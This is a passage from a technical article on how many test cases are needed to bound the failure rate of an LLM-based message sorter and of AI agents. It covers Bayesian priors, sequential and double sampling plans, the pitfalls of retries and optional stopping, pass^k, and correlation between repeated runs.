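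The formula also implies that after an unbroken run of passes of any length, the odds are only slightly better than even that an equally long run of real uses will have no failures. The sorter handles 20 messages in less than 15 minutes on average.

### How far the prior drives the prediction

Laplace illustrated his rule by calculating the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years. He got about 1.8 million to one in favor, and added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more certain. His caveat also applies to the sorter, because the 1% figure for a faultless day depends on the uniform prior as well as the 20 passes.

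Winkler and colleagues criticise the uniform prior because it assigns a 50% chance to a failure rate above 50%, which nobody would believe of a serious product. This has little effect on the daily forecast, because 20 passes have already made such high rates almost impossible. If the team instead starts by assuming that all failure rates between 0 and 10% are equally likely and higher ones are impossible, the chance of a faultless day rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

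What matters far more is how much weight the prior gives to failure rates very close to zero. The Jeffreys prior, which many statisticians prefer as a neutral starting point, is U-shaped and gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100%. It raises the chance of a faultless day to 10%. The effect is greater still if the prior includes some probability that the component never fails at all. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, trace this idea to Harold Jeffreys, who saw a possible need for it more than a century ago. Suppose the team thinks at the outset that there is a 50% chance that the sorter is perfect and otherwise uses the uniform prior:

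| Prior belief about the failure rate | 95% upper limit after 20 passes | Next 20 all pass | Next 2,000 all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 13.3% | 51% | 1.0% |
| Uniform from 0 to 10% | 8.5% | 57% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys | 9.0% | 71% | 10% |
| 50% chance of never failing, otherwise uniform | 0% | 98% | 95.5% |

All four rows use the same 20 passes. In the last row, the team ends up 95.5% sure that its sorter is perfect, so the upper limit is zero. Winkler and colleagues found a similar spread among priors that statisticians call "noninformative". For 20 passes, the upper limits ranged from almost zero to 13.3%. They conclude that such an analysis is not objective.

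Bowyer and colleagues are less concerned about the uniform prior. They tested it on simulated components whose accuracies clustered around particular values, and found that the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples but improved quickly as the number of cases grew. More tests also bring the forecasts for the sorter closer together. After 2,995 passes, the uniform prior gives a 60% chance of a faultless day and the Jeffreys prior gives 77%. But with only 20 passes, the team is forecasting results for 100 times as many cases as it tested, and the forecast depends mostly on the prior.

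A prior that gives perfection a real chance makes sense for a fixed lookup table, which either contains a wrong entry or doesn't. It makes little sense for a sorter that draws its answers at random, because the temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero and customers will always send a few messages that could belong in two queues. The forecasts in the table that don't assume a chance of perfection put the probability of a faultless day at 10% or less. A team with good evidence from earlier versions could justify a more favourable prior, but it would have to present that evidence with the 20 passes. The exact bound of 13.9% needs no prior, so it is easier to defend to someone who doesn't share the team's optimism.

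## Setting the number of tests and handling a failure

The 20 passes leave an upper bound of 13.9%, far above the team's 1% limit. To plan a stronger test, the team can take the equation behind that bound and solve it for the number of cases instead of the failure rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.01$ this gives 298.07, which rounds up to the 299 passes listed earlier. The limit on urgent messages requires 2,995 passes. *Sample size required for no failures*, a guide from the Python library `reliability`, gives the same number for testing a batch of LEDs. The 299 messages arrive in under four hours, but the 2,995 urgent ones take 75 days, and someone would have to pick them out of about 150,000 messages.

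These are zero-failure plans, in which one failure is enough to fail the component. A plan can also allow up to $c$ failures if it has more cases. The number of cases must be large enough that a component exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} \le 0.05.$$

*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on how manufacturers inspect deliveries of parts, uses this sum for the probability of accepting a delivery.

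| Failures allowed | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Cases needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The three plans in each column support the same claim with the same confidence, provided the team picks one before testing starts. They differ in how often they reject a component that is good enough.

### How often a good component passes

A plan's *operating characteristic* is the chance that a component passes, worked out for each possible true failure rate.

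| True failure rate | 20 cases, no failures | 299 cases, no failures | 473 cases, up to 1 | 628 cases, up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 82% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 20% | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A sorter that misroutes 0.5% of messages has half the failure rate the team allows, but it would fail the 299-case plan 78% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate below about 0.035%. Good components are more likely to pass the larger plans because a single failure doesn't decide the result.

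In *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for testers at the US Department of Defense, Truett (2013) blames this problem on requirements that specify a single number. Suppose a system may fail at most 10% of the time, and the testers allow up to two failures in 50 trials. A system that fails 5% of the time would pass this test only 54% of the time. If the testers allowed only one failure, it would pass 28% of the time. Truett advises planners to specify two performance levels, one that should pass and one that should fail, and to set an acceptable risk of error at each.

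The test should fail a sorter with a 1% failure rate. If the team also wants a sorter with a 0.5% failure rate to pass 90% of the time, it needs about 2,550 cases and can allow 17 failures. If it expects its sorter's failure rate to be well below 0.5%, 473 cases with one failure allowed are enough, since a sorter with a 0.1% failure rate would pass 92% of the time. The team can decide whether it takes less work to run more tests or to get the sorter's failure rate well below 1%.

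Failing a test plan doesn't prove that a component's failure rate is above the limit. One failure in 299 cases gives an upper bound of about 1.6%, so the true rate could be on either side of 1%. The team would need seven failures in 299 to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 1%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, therefore uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. If an agent has to succeed 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, the verdict is inconclusive, because its true success rate could be as low as 79%. At the same 90% success rate, 200 trials would be enough for a pass. By this standard, the sorter's 20 passes are also inconclusive.

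### What 20 cases can detect

Small suites are much better at catching bad components than at confirming good ones. If a sorter misroutes 20% of messages, 20 random cases will include at least one failure 98.8% of the time. If it misroutes 1%, they will include one only 18% of the time. Twenty cases can therefore reveal a badly broken prompt, but they would usually miss a problem of the size the team cares about.

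Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks makes sense early on, when changes have large effects, and it adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder suites to detect smaller effects. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives an example of a prompt change that raises the success rate from 30% to 80%. The developers started with about 20 queries, on which such a change would raise the expected number of successes from 6 to 16, which is hard to miss. If a change to the sorter halved its failure rate from 2% to 1%, the expected number of passes on 20 tests would rise only from 19.6 to 19.8, and each version would get a perfect score more than half the time.

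Tasks drawn from real failures can show whether a known problem has gone away. But they are not a random sample, so even 50 passes would not give a valid bound on the failure rate.

### After a failure: the reactor protection case

Eventually a case will fail, and the team will want to fix the sorter and test it again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem after one of them joined discussions about a nuclear reactor. Its main protection system used software to shut the reactor down when sensor readings showed danger. The design allowed the system to fail at most once in every 1,000 times a shutdown was needed. This requirement was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. The utility company offered the regulator a statistical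 demonstration, separate from the licensing process, that the software met the requirement.

The company had a simulator that could produce demands representative of real use, and both sides accepted that they could tell whether the software had handled each one correctly. They agreed that the software had to handle 5,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, 4,603 are enough, since $\ln 0.01 / \ln 0.999 = 4{,}602.9$.

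If the software failed during the test, the regulator would insist on a fix, because it would not accept a reactor with a known fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test at the same length. This seemed cautious, since it gave no credit for the demands the software had handled before the failure.

Littlewood and Wright showed that this approach is not always cautious, because it also ignores the failure. A failure on the tenth demand suggests that the software is poor, perhaps because the developers worked badly or the problem is hard. And if the company can restart as often as it likes, any software that sometimes works will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes anything. If the sorter's failure rate is exactly 1%, it has a 5% chance of passing 299 fresh cases, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with 299 fresh cases each.

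They instead calculate how many demands the software must face in total, given the number of failures so far. They used a uniform prior and required a 99% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The totals are one lower than those from the classical calculation.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for 99% probability that the next 46 all succeed |
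|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

To find the length of the next test, the company subtracts the demands already run from the total in the middle column. If the software fails on the first demand, it must handle 6,634 more without a failure, far more than the original test required. If it fails on the last of the 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more. The two approaches agree when the failure comes on demand 2,033. In the paper's example, the software fails on demand 1,200, so the next test should have 6,635 − 1,200 = 5,435 demands. The 5,335 printed in the paper is a mistake. If the software fails again 2,500 demands later, the company has run 3,700 in all and needs another 4,702.

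Littlewood and Wright preferred the stricter totals in the right-hand column. Having 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 doesn't tell the operator how likely the system is to work over the next year, because the remaining 1% covers every higher rate, however bad. They therefore set the requirement as a prediction about future demands, and chose 46 demands so that both columns start at the same total. Under this rule, every failure makes the next test longer than the original one. Even after a failure on demand 4,602, the software must handle another 4,627.

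The subtraction works at any point only if the demands run in random order. For the reactor, running them in batches by type of accident, such as a burst pipe, was convenient. If the company does that, it has to finish all 4,602 before counting the failures, because the first failure in a batch may not be the first in a random order. A team whose test software runs all the billing messages before the delivery messages also has to finish every test before counting.

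For the sorter, the totals are 299, 473 and 628, as given earlier. If case 100 fails, the team needs 373 more passes. If case 250 fails, it needs only 223 more under the rule, which is probably too lenient for a language model. Littlewood and Wright assumed that a fix leaves the failure rate no worse than before, but acknowledged that a bad fix could make it much worse. Adding a sentence to a prompt can change the answer to any message, including those that passed. The team could guard against this by requiring the repaired version to pass at least 299 new messages, and more if the failure came before case 174.

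### Retrying failed cases

A long suite will often fail because of a single case, so it is tempting to rerun that case. *evals are not flaky tests* (2025), a software engineer's blog post, calculates that each test in a suite of 1,024 must fail less than about once in 10,000 runs for the suite to have a 90% chance of passing. Many programming teams automatically retry unreliable tests and count a test as passed if any attempt succeeds.

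A test that allows retries measures whether at least one attempt succeeds. If a component succeeds 90% of the time, a test that allows three attempts passes 99.9% of the time. If a change to the prompt then lowers the success rate to 50%, the test still passes 87.5% of the time, so the engineers may not notice the drop until much later.

The effect on a whole suite is larger. Suppose the sorter has a 10% chance of misrouting any message, whatever its content. It has practically no chance of passing 299 cases that run once each. With up to three attempts per case, a case fails only if all three go wrong, which happens one time in 1,000. The sorter would then pass the whole suite 74% of the time, and the team would announce a failure rate below 1% when the true rate was 10%. Retries hide only the failures that come from random variation, so they would make no difference if the sorter instead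 misrouted every Portuguese message and nothing else.

Anthropic uses the name pass@k for the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. This measure makes sense when someone can recognise a good attempt, such as when a programmer asks for several solutions and keeps one that works. The sorter sends each customer's message to one queue and has no way to detect a wrong answer, so the score has to use the first attempt. The team can still rerun a failed case to learn whether it always fails or only sometimes, as long as the rerun doesn't change the score.

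Retries are reasonable when the failure comes from something outside the component. The blog post gives the example of deterministic software that depends on another company's service, which is occasionally unavailable. If a request to the model times out and the live sorter would resend it, the test should resend it too.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A team can also distort the result without repeating any case. Suppose it plans 299 cases and one fails. One failure in 473 cases would support the same claim, so the team adds 174 more. If another case fails, it extends the test to 628. Under each plan alone, a sorter with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing. That rises to 7.6% if the team is willing to extend the test once, and 9.3% if it is willing to extend it twice. With unlimited extensions, the sorter would eventually pass.

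Statisticians call this *optional stopping*. The ordinary confidence interval is valid when the number of cases is chosen in advance, but *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it may fail when the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) traces the problem to repeated checking, using simulated rankings with up to 2,000 test items. When six models were equally good, two standard methods made errors in 3.3% and 3.6% of tests if the evaluator looked at the results once, at a planned point. The same methods became unreliable when the evaluator kept checking.

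Littlewood and Wright's totals also have this weakness if someone reads them as classical confidence levels. Suppose the software's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the fixes change nothing. If the company allowed for up to two failures, the software would have about a 2% chance of passing, twice the nominal 1%. Three attempts at the original test would give it a 3% chance. The stopping rule doesn't affect the probability in their Bayesian calculation, which uses only the numbers of demands and failures, but the result does depend on the uniform prior they assumed.

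If one failure is bad luck, the simplest honest response is to finish the planned cases and report the resulting upper bound on the failure rate. For one failure in 299 cases, that bound is the 1.6% given above. The team can then plan a new test, but it should report the results of both tests.

### Tests that allow for an early look

A team that may want to extend a test can build that option into the plan. Manufacturers have long used *double sampling*, in which the inspector accepts a delivery if the sample has very few defects, rejects it if it has many, and takes another sample if the number is in between. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single sample of 134 parts with up to two samples of 88. Both plans accept slightly less than 8% of deliveries in which 5% of the parts are defective, but the double plan requires fewer inspections on average.

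In one possible double plan for the sorter, the team runs 350 cases and accepts the sorter if none fails. If exactly one fails, the team continues to a total of 514 cases and accepts the sorter if there are no more failures. A sorter with a 1% failure rate has a 3.0% chance of being accepted at the first stage and a 2.0% chance at the second, for a total of the permitted 5%. The first stage alone has 51 more cases than the zero-failure plan, but a sorter with a 0.1% failure rate passes the double plan 91% of the time instead of 74%.

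A *sequential test* goes further and lets the team look after every case. The team keeps a score that compares two explanations of the results, a failure rate of 0.1% and a failure rate of 1%:

$$S = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{\text{passes}} \times \left(\frac{0.001}{0.01}\right)^{\text{failures}}.$$

The score starts at 1. Each pass raises it by about 0.9%, and each failure divides it by 10. The team stops and claims a failure rate below 1% as soon as the score reaches 20.

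This is valid because the average score of sorters with a true failure rate of 1% or more never rises above 1, whatever the stopping rule. At a rate of exactly 1%, the average factor per case is $0.99 \times 1.00909 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$, and at higher rates it is below 1. If more than 1 in 20 of these sorters reached a score of 20, their average score would be above 1. The chance of a false claim is therefore at most 5%, however often the team checks the score. A score with this property is called an *e-process*.

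With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 332 cases, compared with 299 in the fixed plan. With one failure, it takes 587 cases instead of 473, and with two it takes 842 instead of 628. The extra cases are needed because the tester can look at the results at any time. A sorter with a failure rate of 0.1% will pass by case 587 about 90% of the time.

The team can also give up on the sorter if the score falls to 0.1, which happens if the first case fails or if two of the first 256 fail. A sorter with a failure rate of 0.1% has at most a 10% chance of being given up on this way. With both an upper and a lower limit on the score, the procedure is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

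Bhardwaj applies Wald's sequential test to AI agents to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one. The paper compares a fixed test of 109 trials with a sequential test that needs an average of 52 trials if the agent still succeeds 90% of the time and 34 if its success rate has dropped to 80%. But the paper's formulas give an average of about 54 in both cases, which is about half as many trials as the fixed test.

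### Choosing the next case from earlier results

Some methods use the results so far to choose which case to run next as well as when to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, designed such a method for large benchmarks, where the aim is to estimate a model's average score within a chosen margin of error. It works in repeated steps:

1. The program evaluates a few questions, then divides the whole benchmark into groups of questions that are likely to have similar scores, judging by the evaluated questions they most resemble.
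2. It calculates the average score and margin of error in each group.
3. It draws the next question from the group where one more result would reduce the overall uncertainty most.
4. It stops when the combined margin is small enough or the questions run out.

Groups with nearly uniform results need fewer tests. If a model gets almost every easy arithmetic question right, a few of those questions are enough to estimate its score on the rest.

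Wang and colleagues report that Cer-Eval needs 20% to 40% fewer test questions, with a 95% guarantee. When they tested GPT-4o and accepted a margin of error 1.5 times that of the full benchmark, Cer-Eval needed 30% to 40% fewer questions on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and on a set of mathematics problems. On AlpacaEval, which compares written answers, it needed only 10% fewer.

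These savings are relative to running every question. Under the formula Wang and colleagues use for the full benchmark's margin, a random sample of 44% of the questions gives a margin 1.5 times as wide. An evaluator who knew in advance that this margin was acceptable could therefore save 56% with an ordinary fixed sample. Cer-Eval is more useful when nobody knows beforehand how many questions are needed, or when the evaluator needs the full benchmark's precision. In the second case, it still saved 5% to 10%.

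*CELEUS* (2026) also questions the guarantee, pointing out that Wang and colleagues proved it for groups fixed in advance, while the practical program keeps redrawing the groups using the results. In a simulation built to examine this problem, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when testing stopped, more than three times the 5% the guarantee allows. Wang and colleagues saw no misses in their own simulations, but they ran each scenario only 20 times.

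*CELEUS* proposes a replacement based on e-processes, whose intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time in the same simulation. A smaller language model helps predict which questions the main model will get wrong. The program is more likely to pick questions where the prediction seems uncertain, and it weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. On MMLU it needed 16% to 37% fewer questions than Cer-Eval. But it still took about 3,200 to 5,800 questions, depending on the benchmark, to produce an interval five percentage points wide. The sorter's whole limit is one percentage point, so the simple score above suits the team's claim much better.

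The UK AI Security Institute's program optstop has a similar limitation for this purpose. It stops sampling once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine trial evaluations, each with about 2,000 planned runs, it removed 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the average score by only 0.6 percentage points. Pilditch warns that any early stopping can miss rare events, so the program samples more cautiously when a model's success rate is below 1%. This safeguard is meant for rare successes, such as a model occasionally completing a dangerous task. It doesn't apply to the sorter, which fails rarely and has a success rate near 100%. A team using the program would have to count misrouted messages as successes and set a much narrower interval than the five percentage points used in those trials.

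## Repeating old cases compared with adding new ones

A plan for 299 cases requires someone to collect 299 messages and decide the right queue for each. Running the sorter again on messages the team already has takes almost no effort. If the team ran each of its 20 messages 15 times and every run passed, it would have 300 passes, one more than the plan calls for. A program that only counted passes would report an upper bound of 0.99% on the failure rate.

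Even if the team drew its 20 messages at random from real mail, the 0.99% figure is correct only if running an old message again is as informative as running a new one for the first time.

### The two extremes

If the sorter is equally likely to fail on every message, the team's 300 passes on 20 messages are as good as 300 passes on 300 messages. The upper bound on the sorter's failure rate is then about 1%.

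If the sorter always handles a given message correctly or always handles it wrongly, the first run of each message shows which, and the other 14 add no information. The 300 passes then provide only as much evidence as 20, and the bound stays at 13.9%.

A sorter that misroutes 10% of the mail at random has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 300 runs in a row. But if it misroutes every message in Portuguese and no others, and 10% of the mail is in Portuguese, then 20 random messages will include no Portuguese about 12% of the time. In that case, the sorter passes all 300 runs, and it would still pass if the same 20 messages were repeated for 3,000 runs.

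The 300 passes let the team say with 95% confidence that the sorter's average failure rate on these 20 messages is below 1%. If that rate is $p$, the chance of passing every run is at most $(1-p)^{300}$, however the failures are spread among the messages, and this is below 5% when $p$ is 1% or more. In NIST's terms this is a result about benchmark accuracy, so it doesn't establish the team's claim about next quarter's mail.

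### Effective sample size

Real components fall between the extremes. Statisticians describe the position with the *intraclass correlation*, written here as $r$, which is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same case:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the failure rate from one case to another, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of a single case. The value of $r$ is 0 when all messages fail at the same rate and 1 when each message always passes or always fails.

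Researchers in education and medicine face the same problem when they study whole classes or all the patients of one doctor. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the *design effect*. With $m$ runs per case it is

$$1 + (m-1)\,r,$$

and dividing the total number of runs by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative. For 15 runs per message and $r = 0.5$, the design effect is 8. The 300 runs are worth about 38 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 7.7%.

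| Correlation between runs of a case, $r$ | Design effect | What 300 runs on 20 cases are worth | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 58 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 38 | 7.7% |
| 0.75 | 11.5 | 26 | 10.8% |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 13.9% |

More repeats soon stop helping. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of cases divided by $r$. At $r = 0.5$, the effective sample size for the 20 messages can never exceed 40, so even a million runs would leave the bound at 7.2%. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients, noting that if everyone in a practice were identical, measuring more than one of them would have no advantage.

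The design effect was derived for margins of error, so applying it to an unbroken run of passes is an approximation. At $r = 0.5$ it is slightly cautious. The least favourable sorter with that correlation misroutes about 14% of messages slightly more than half the time and never misroutes the rest. It has a 5% chance of 300 passes despite an overall failure rate of 7.5%. If failure rates vary more smoothly between messages, following a beta distribution, the overall failure rate that gives the same 5% chance is about 4.5%.

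### Finding a value for r

The team can't calculate $r$ from its own results. With 300 passes, both variances in the formula are zero, so $r$ is zero divided by zero. The team has to get the value from other data, such as results from an earlier version of the sorter that sometimes failed, or published measurements on similar work.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this correlation for programming. They tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from the coding-practice site LeetCode, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. At the median correlation, the sorter's 300 runs would count as 26 independent ones, and the bound would be 10.8%.

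Agents that search the web are less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They found correlations between runs on the same question of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where it was right 6.6% of the time. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations within student groups between 0 and 0.20, so two runs of a model on one question are usually much more alike than two students in the same group.

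None of these figures was measured on a message sorter that rarely fails, and $r$ depends on the settings as well as the task. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and warn that their results apply only at that setting. Lowering the temperature pushes $r$ towards 1. Miller (2024) gives an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, using true-or-false questions where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so the variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples. The total variance stays the same, so a test with one run per question is no more precise, and repeating a question adds no information.

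A team without good data on $r$ can always assume $r = 1$ and count each message once. This can make the bound higher than necessary but never too low.

### pass^k

Some teams repeat each case to measure consistency, and report *pass^k*, the probability that $k$ runs of the same case all pass, averaged over the cases. The measure comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. If a case passes $c$ of its $n$ runs, the estimate is

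$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over cases of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain no failure. For a case that passes 8 runs out of 10, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three are free of failures, so the estimate for $k = 3$ is 47%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, and this shortcut is too high on average because it ignores the error in the 80%.

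Another shortcut, cubing the average pass rate of the whole suite, errs in the opposite direction and underestimates pass^3 when some cases are more reliable than others. Suppose half the cases pass every time and the other half pass 50% of the time. The average pass rate is 75%, and cubing it gives 42%. But the reliable half passes three runs in a row 100% of the time and the unreliable half 12.5% of the time, so the true pass^3 is 56%. If $p$ is a case's pass rate, then for $k > 1$ the average of $p^k$ is at least as large as the average $p$ raised to the power $k$, and the two are equal only if every case has the same pass rate.

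Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents uses the shortcut. It notes that each task has its own success rate, then calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per trial passes three trials about 42% of the time. It also says that pass^k falls to 0% by $k = 10$. In the example above, pass^k would still be 50% at $k = 10$.

With real agents, the error can be much larger. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives about 2%, but the measured pass^8 was close to 25%. The agent was much more consistent than the shortcut implies because it completed some tasks every time.

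Researchers still use pass^k: *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench's successor to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-run pass rate to measure robustness. A ratio of 1 means that an agent succeeds three times at any task it can do once. Like the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, this ratio doesn't penalise mistakes that an agent makes every time.

The team's claim depends on the single-run pass rate on new messages, because the sorter gets one attempt at each message. The 300 passes give a perfect pass^15, but only for the 20 messages the team ran. The pass^k metric matters more for a component that receives the same request repeatedly, such as an agent that prepares the same report every morning.

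### How much identical runs differ

Several studies from 2026 measure how much agents' results vary when the same setup is run repeatedly. These agents perform long tasks in many steps, so their results vary more than those of a sorter that answers with one queue name would. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software. The study combined three models with two programs for running them as agents and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though every run covered all 500 tasks.

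Over a long task, the small differences that remain at temperature zero can grow. In one pair of runs, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the model planned to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" it in the other. In the first run, it then looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

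Differences of this size can hide real progress. With the median run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. They assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. These numbers apply to comparisons on the same 500 tasks, so even 36 runs would leave the team uncertain about how the agents compare on other tasks.

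Their results also give rough values for $r$. If runs are independent once the task is fixed, the variance of a score on 500 tasks is $\sigma_w^2/500$. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so $\sigma_w^2$ is about $500 \times 0.015^2 = 0.11$. The total variance of its results is $0.344 \times 0.656 = 0.23$, about twice as much, so $r$ is about 0.5. The same calculation for Devstral 2, which solved 63.5%, gives about 0.7. Both values fall within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues found for other agents.

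Agents that operate a computer through its screen show a similar pattern. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeated tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday desktop software tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% every time. Removing the randomness from the model's output helped two of the three smaller models they tested and made the third less reliable. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. Some apparently random failures may therefore come from unclear requirements, which is another reason for the sorter's team to write down its routing rules.

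Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran each of five agents five times on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, the result (pass, partial pass or fail) changed between runs on 18% to 46% of the tasks.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated a single task many more times. They asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and scored the result by how often it ranked a late flight above a punctual one. They paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. In a comparison of two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one would have scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably ranking the agents would take roughly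 39 to 113 runs of each.

All those repeats covered only one task and one year of flights. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, only about a third of the improvement over the original program remained. More runs on the first year's flights, however many, could not have revealed this drop.

### Several cases from one source

Different cases can be correlated too. A benchmark may include 16 questions about one passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller calculated the size of this effect for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times what it would be if the questions were independent, so they gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems,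 each in ten languages, the factor was 1.88, and the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

Miller's correction, the *clustered standard error*, adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

$$SE^2_{\text{clustered}} = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s}).$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of group $c$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score, and $n$ is the number of questions. The added term is positive when scores within a group tend to be high or low together.

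Clustered standard errors work well with hundreds of groups but poorly with a few, because the formula estimates how similar the members of a group are from those few groups alone. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on these errors contained the true accuracy too rarely in small samples. If every case passes, both terms in the formula are zero, so the interval has no width, as with the normal approximation. The Bayesian model that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for grouped questions avoids the zero-width interval, but when every case passes, its result depends heavily on the assumed variation between groups.

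For the sorter, the calculation holds if the team draws single messages at random from a whole quarter's mail, even if two of them come from the same customer. It becomes unreliable if the team draws whole conversations and keeps every message in them, or asks a language model to write ten versions of each complaint.

A simple remedy is to count each conversation as one case that passes only if all its messages pass. Suppose 300 messages from 100 randomly drawn conversations all go to the right queue. The upper bound on the share of conversations with an error is then 3.0%. If the conversations are equally long, the failure rate per message can't be higher than that share.

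### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the team can afford 300 runs. With $n$ cases and $m$ runs of each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

The second term depends only on the total number of runs, which is fixed. The first shrinks as the number of cases grows, so the best division is one run each of as many different cases as possible. The effect on the sorter's bound after 300 passes is large:

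| Division of 300 runs | Upper bound if $r = 0.5$ | Upper bound if $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, 15 runs each | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| 60 cases, 5 runs each | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 cases, 3 runs each | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 150 cases, 2 runs each | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 300 cases, 1 run each | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Only the last row gives the same bound whatever the value of $r$.

An experiment on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, supports this order of priorities. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions until all 200 were used and then varying the wording of the prompt. The sorter's team shouldn't copy that last step, because the prompt is part of the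 component it wants to certify.

The calculation changes if new cases cost much more than runs. If preparing a case costs $C$ and a run costs $c$, the number of runs per case that gives the most precision for the money is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{C}{c}}.$$

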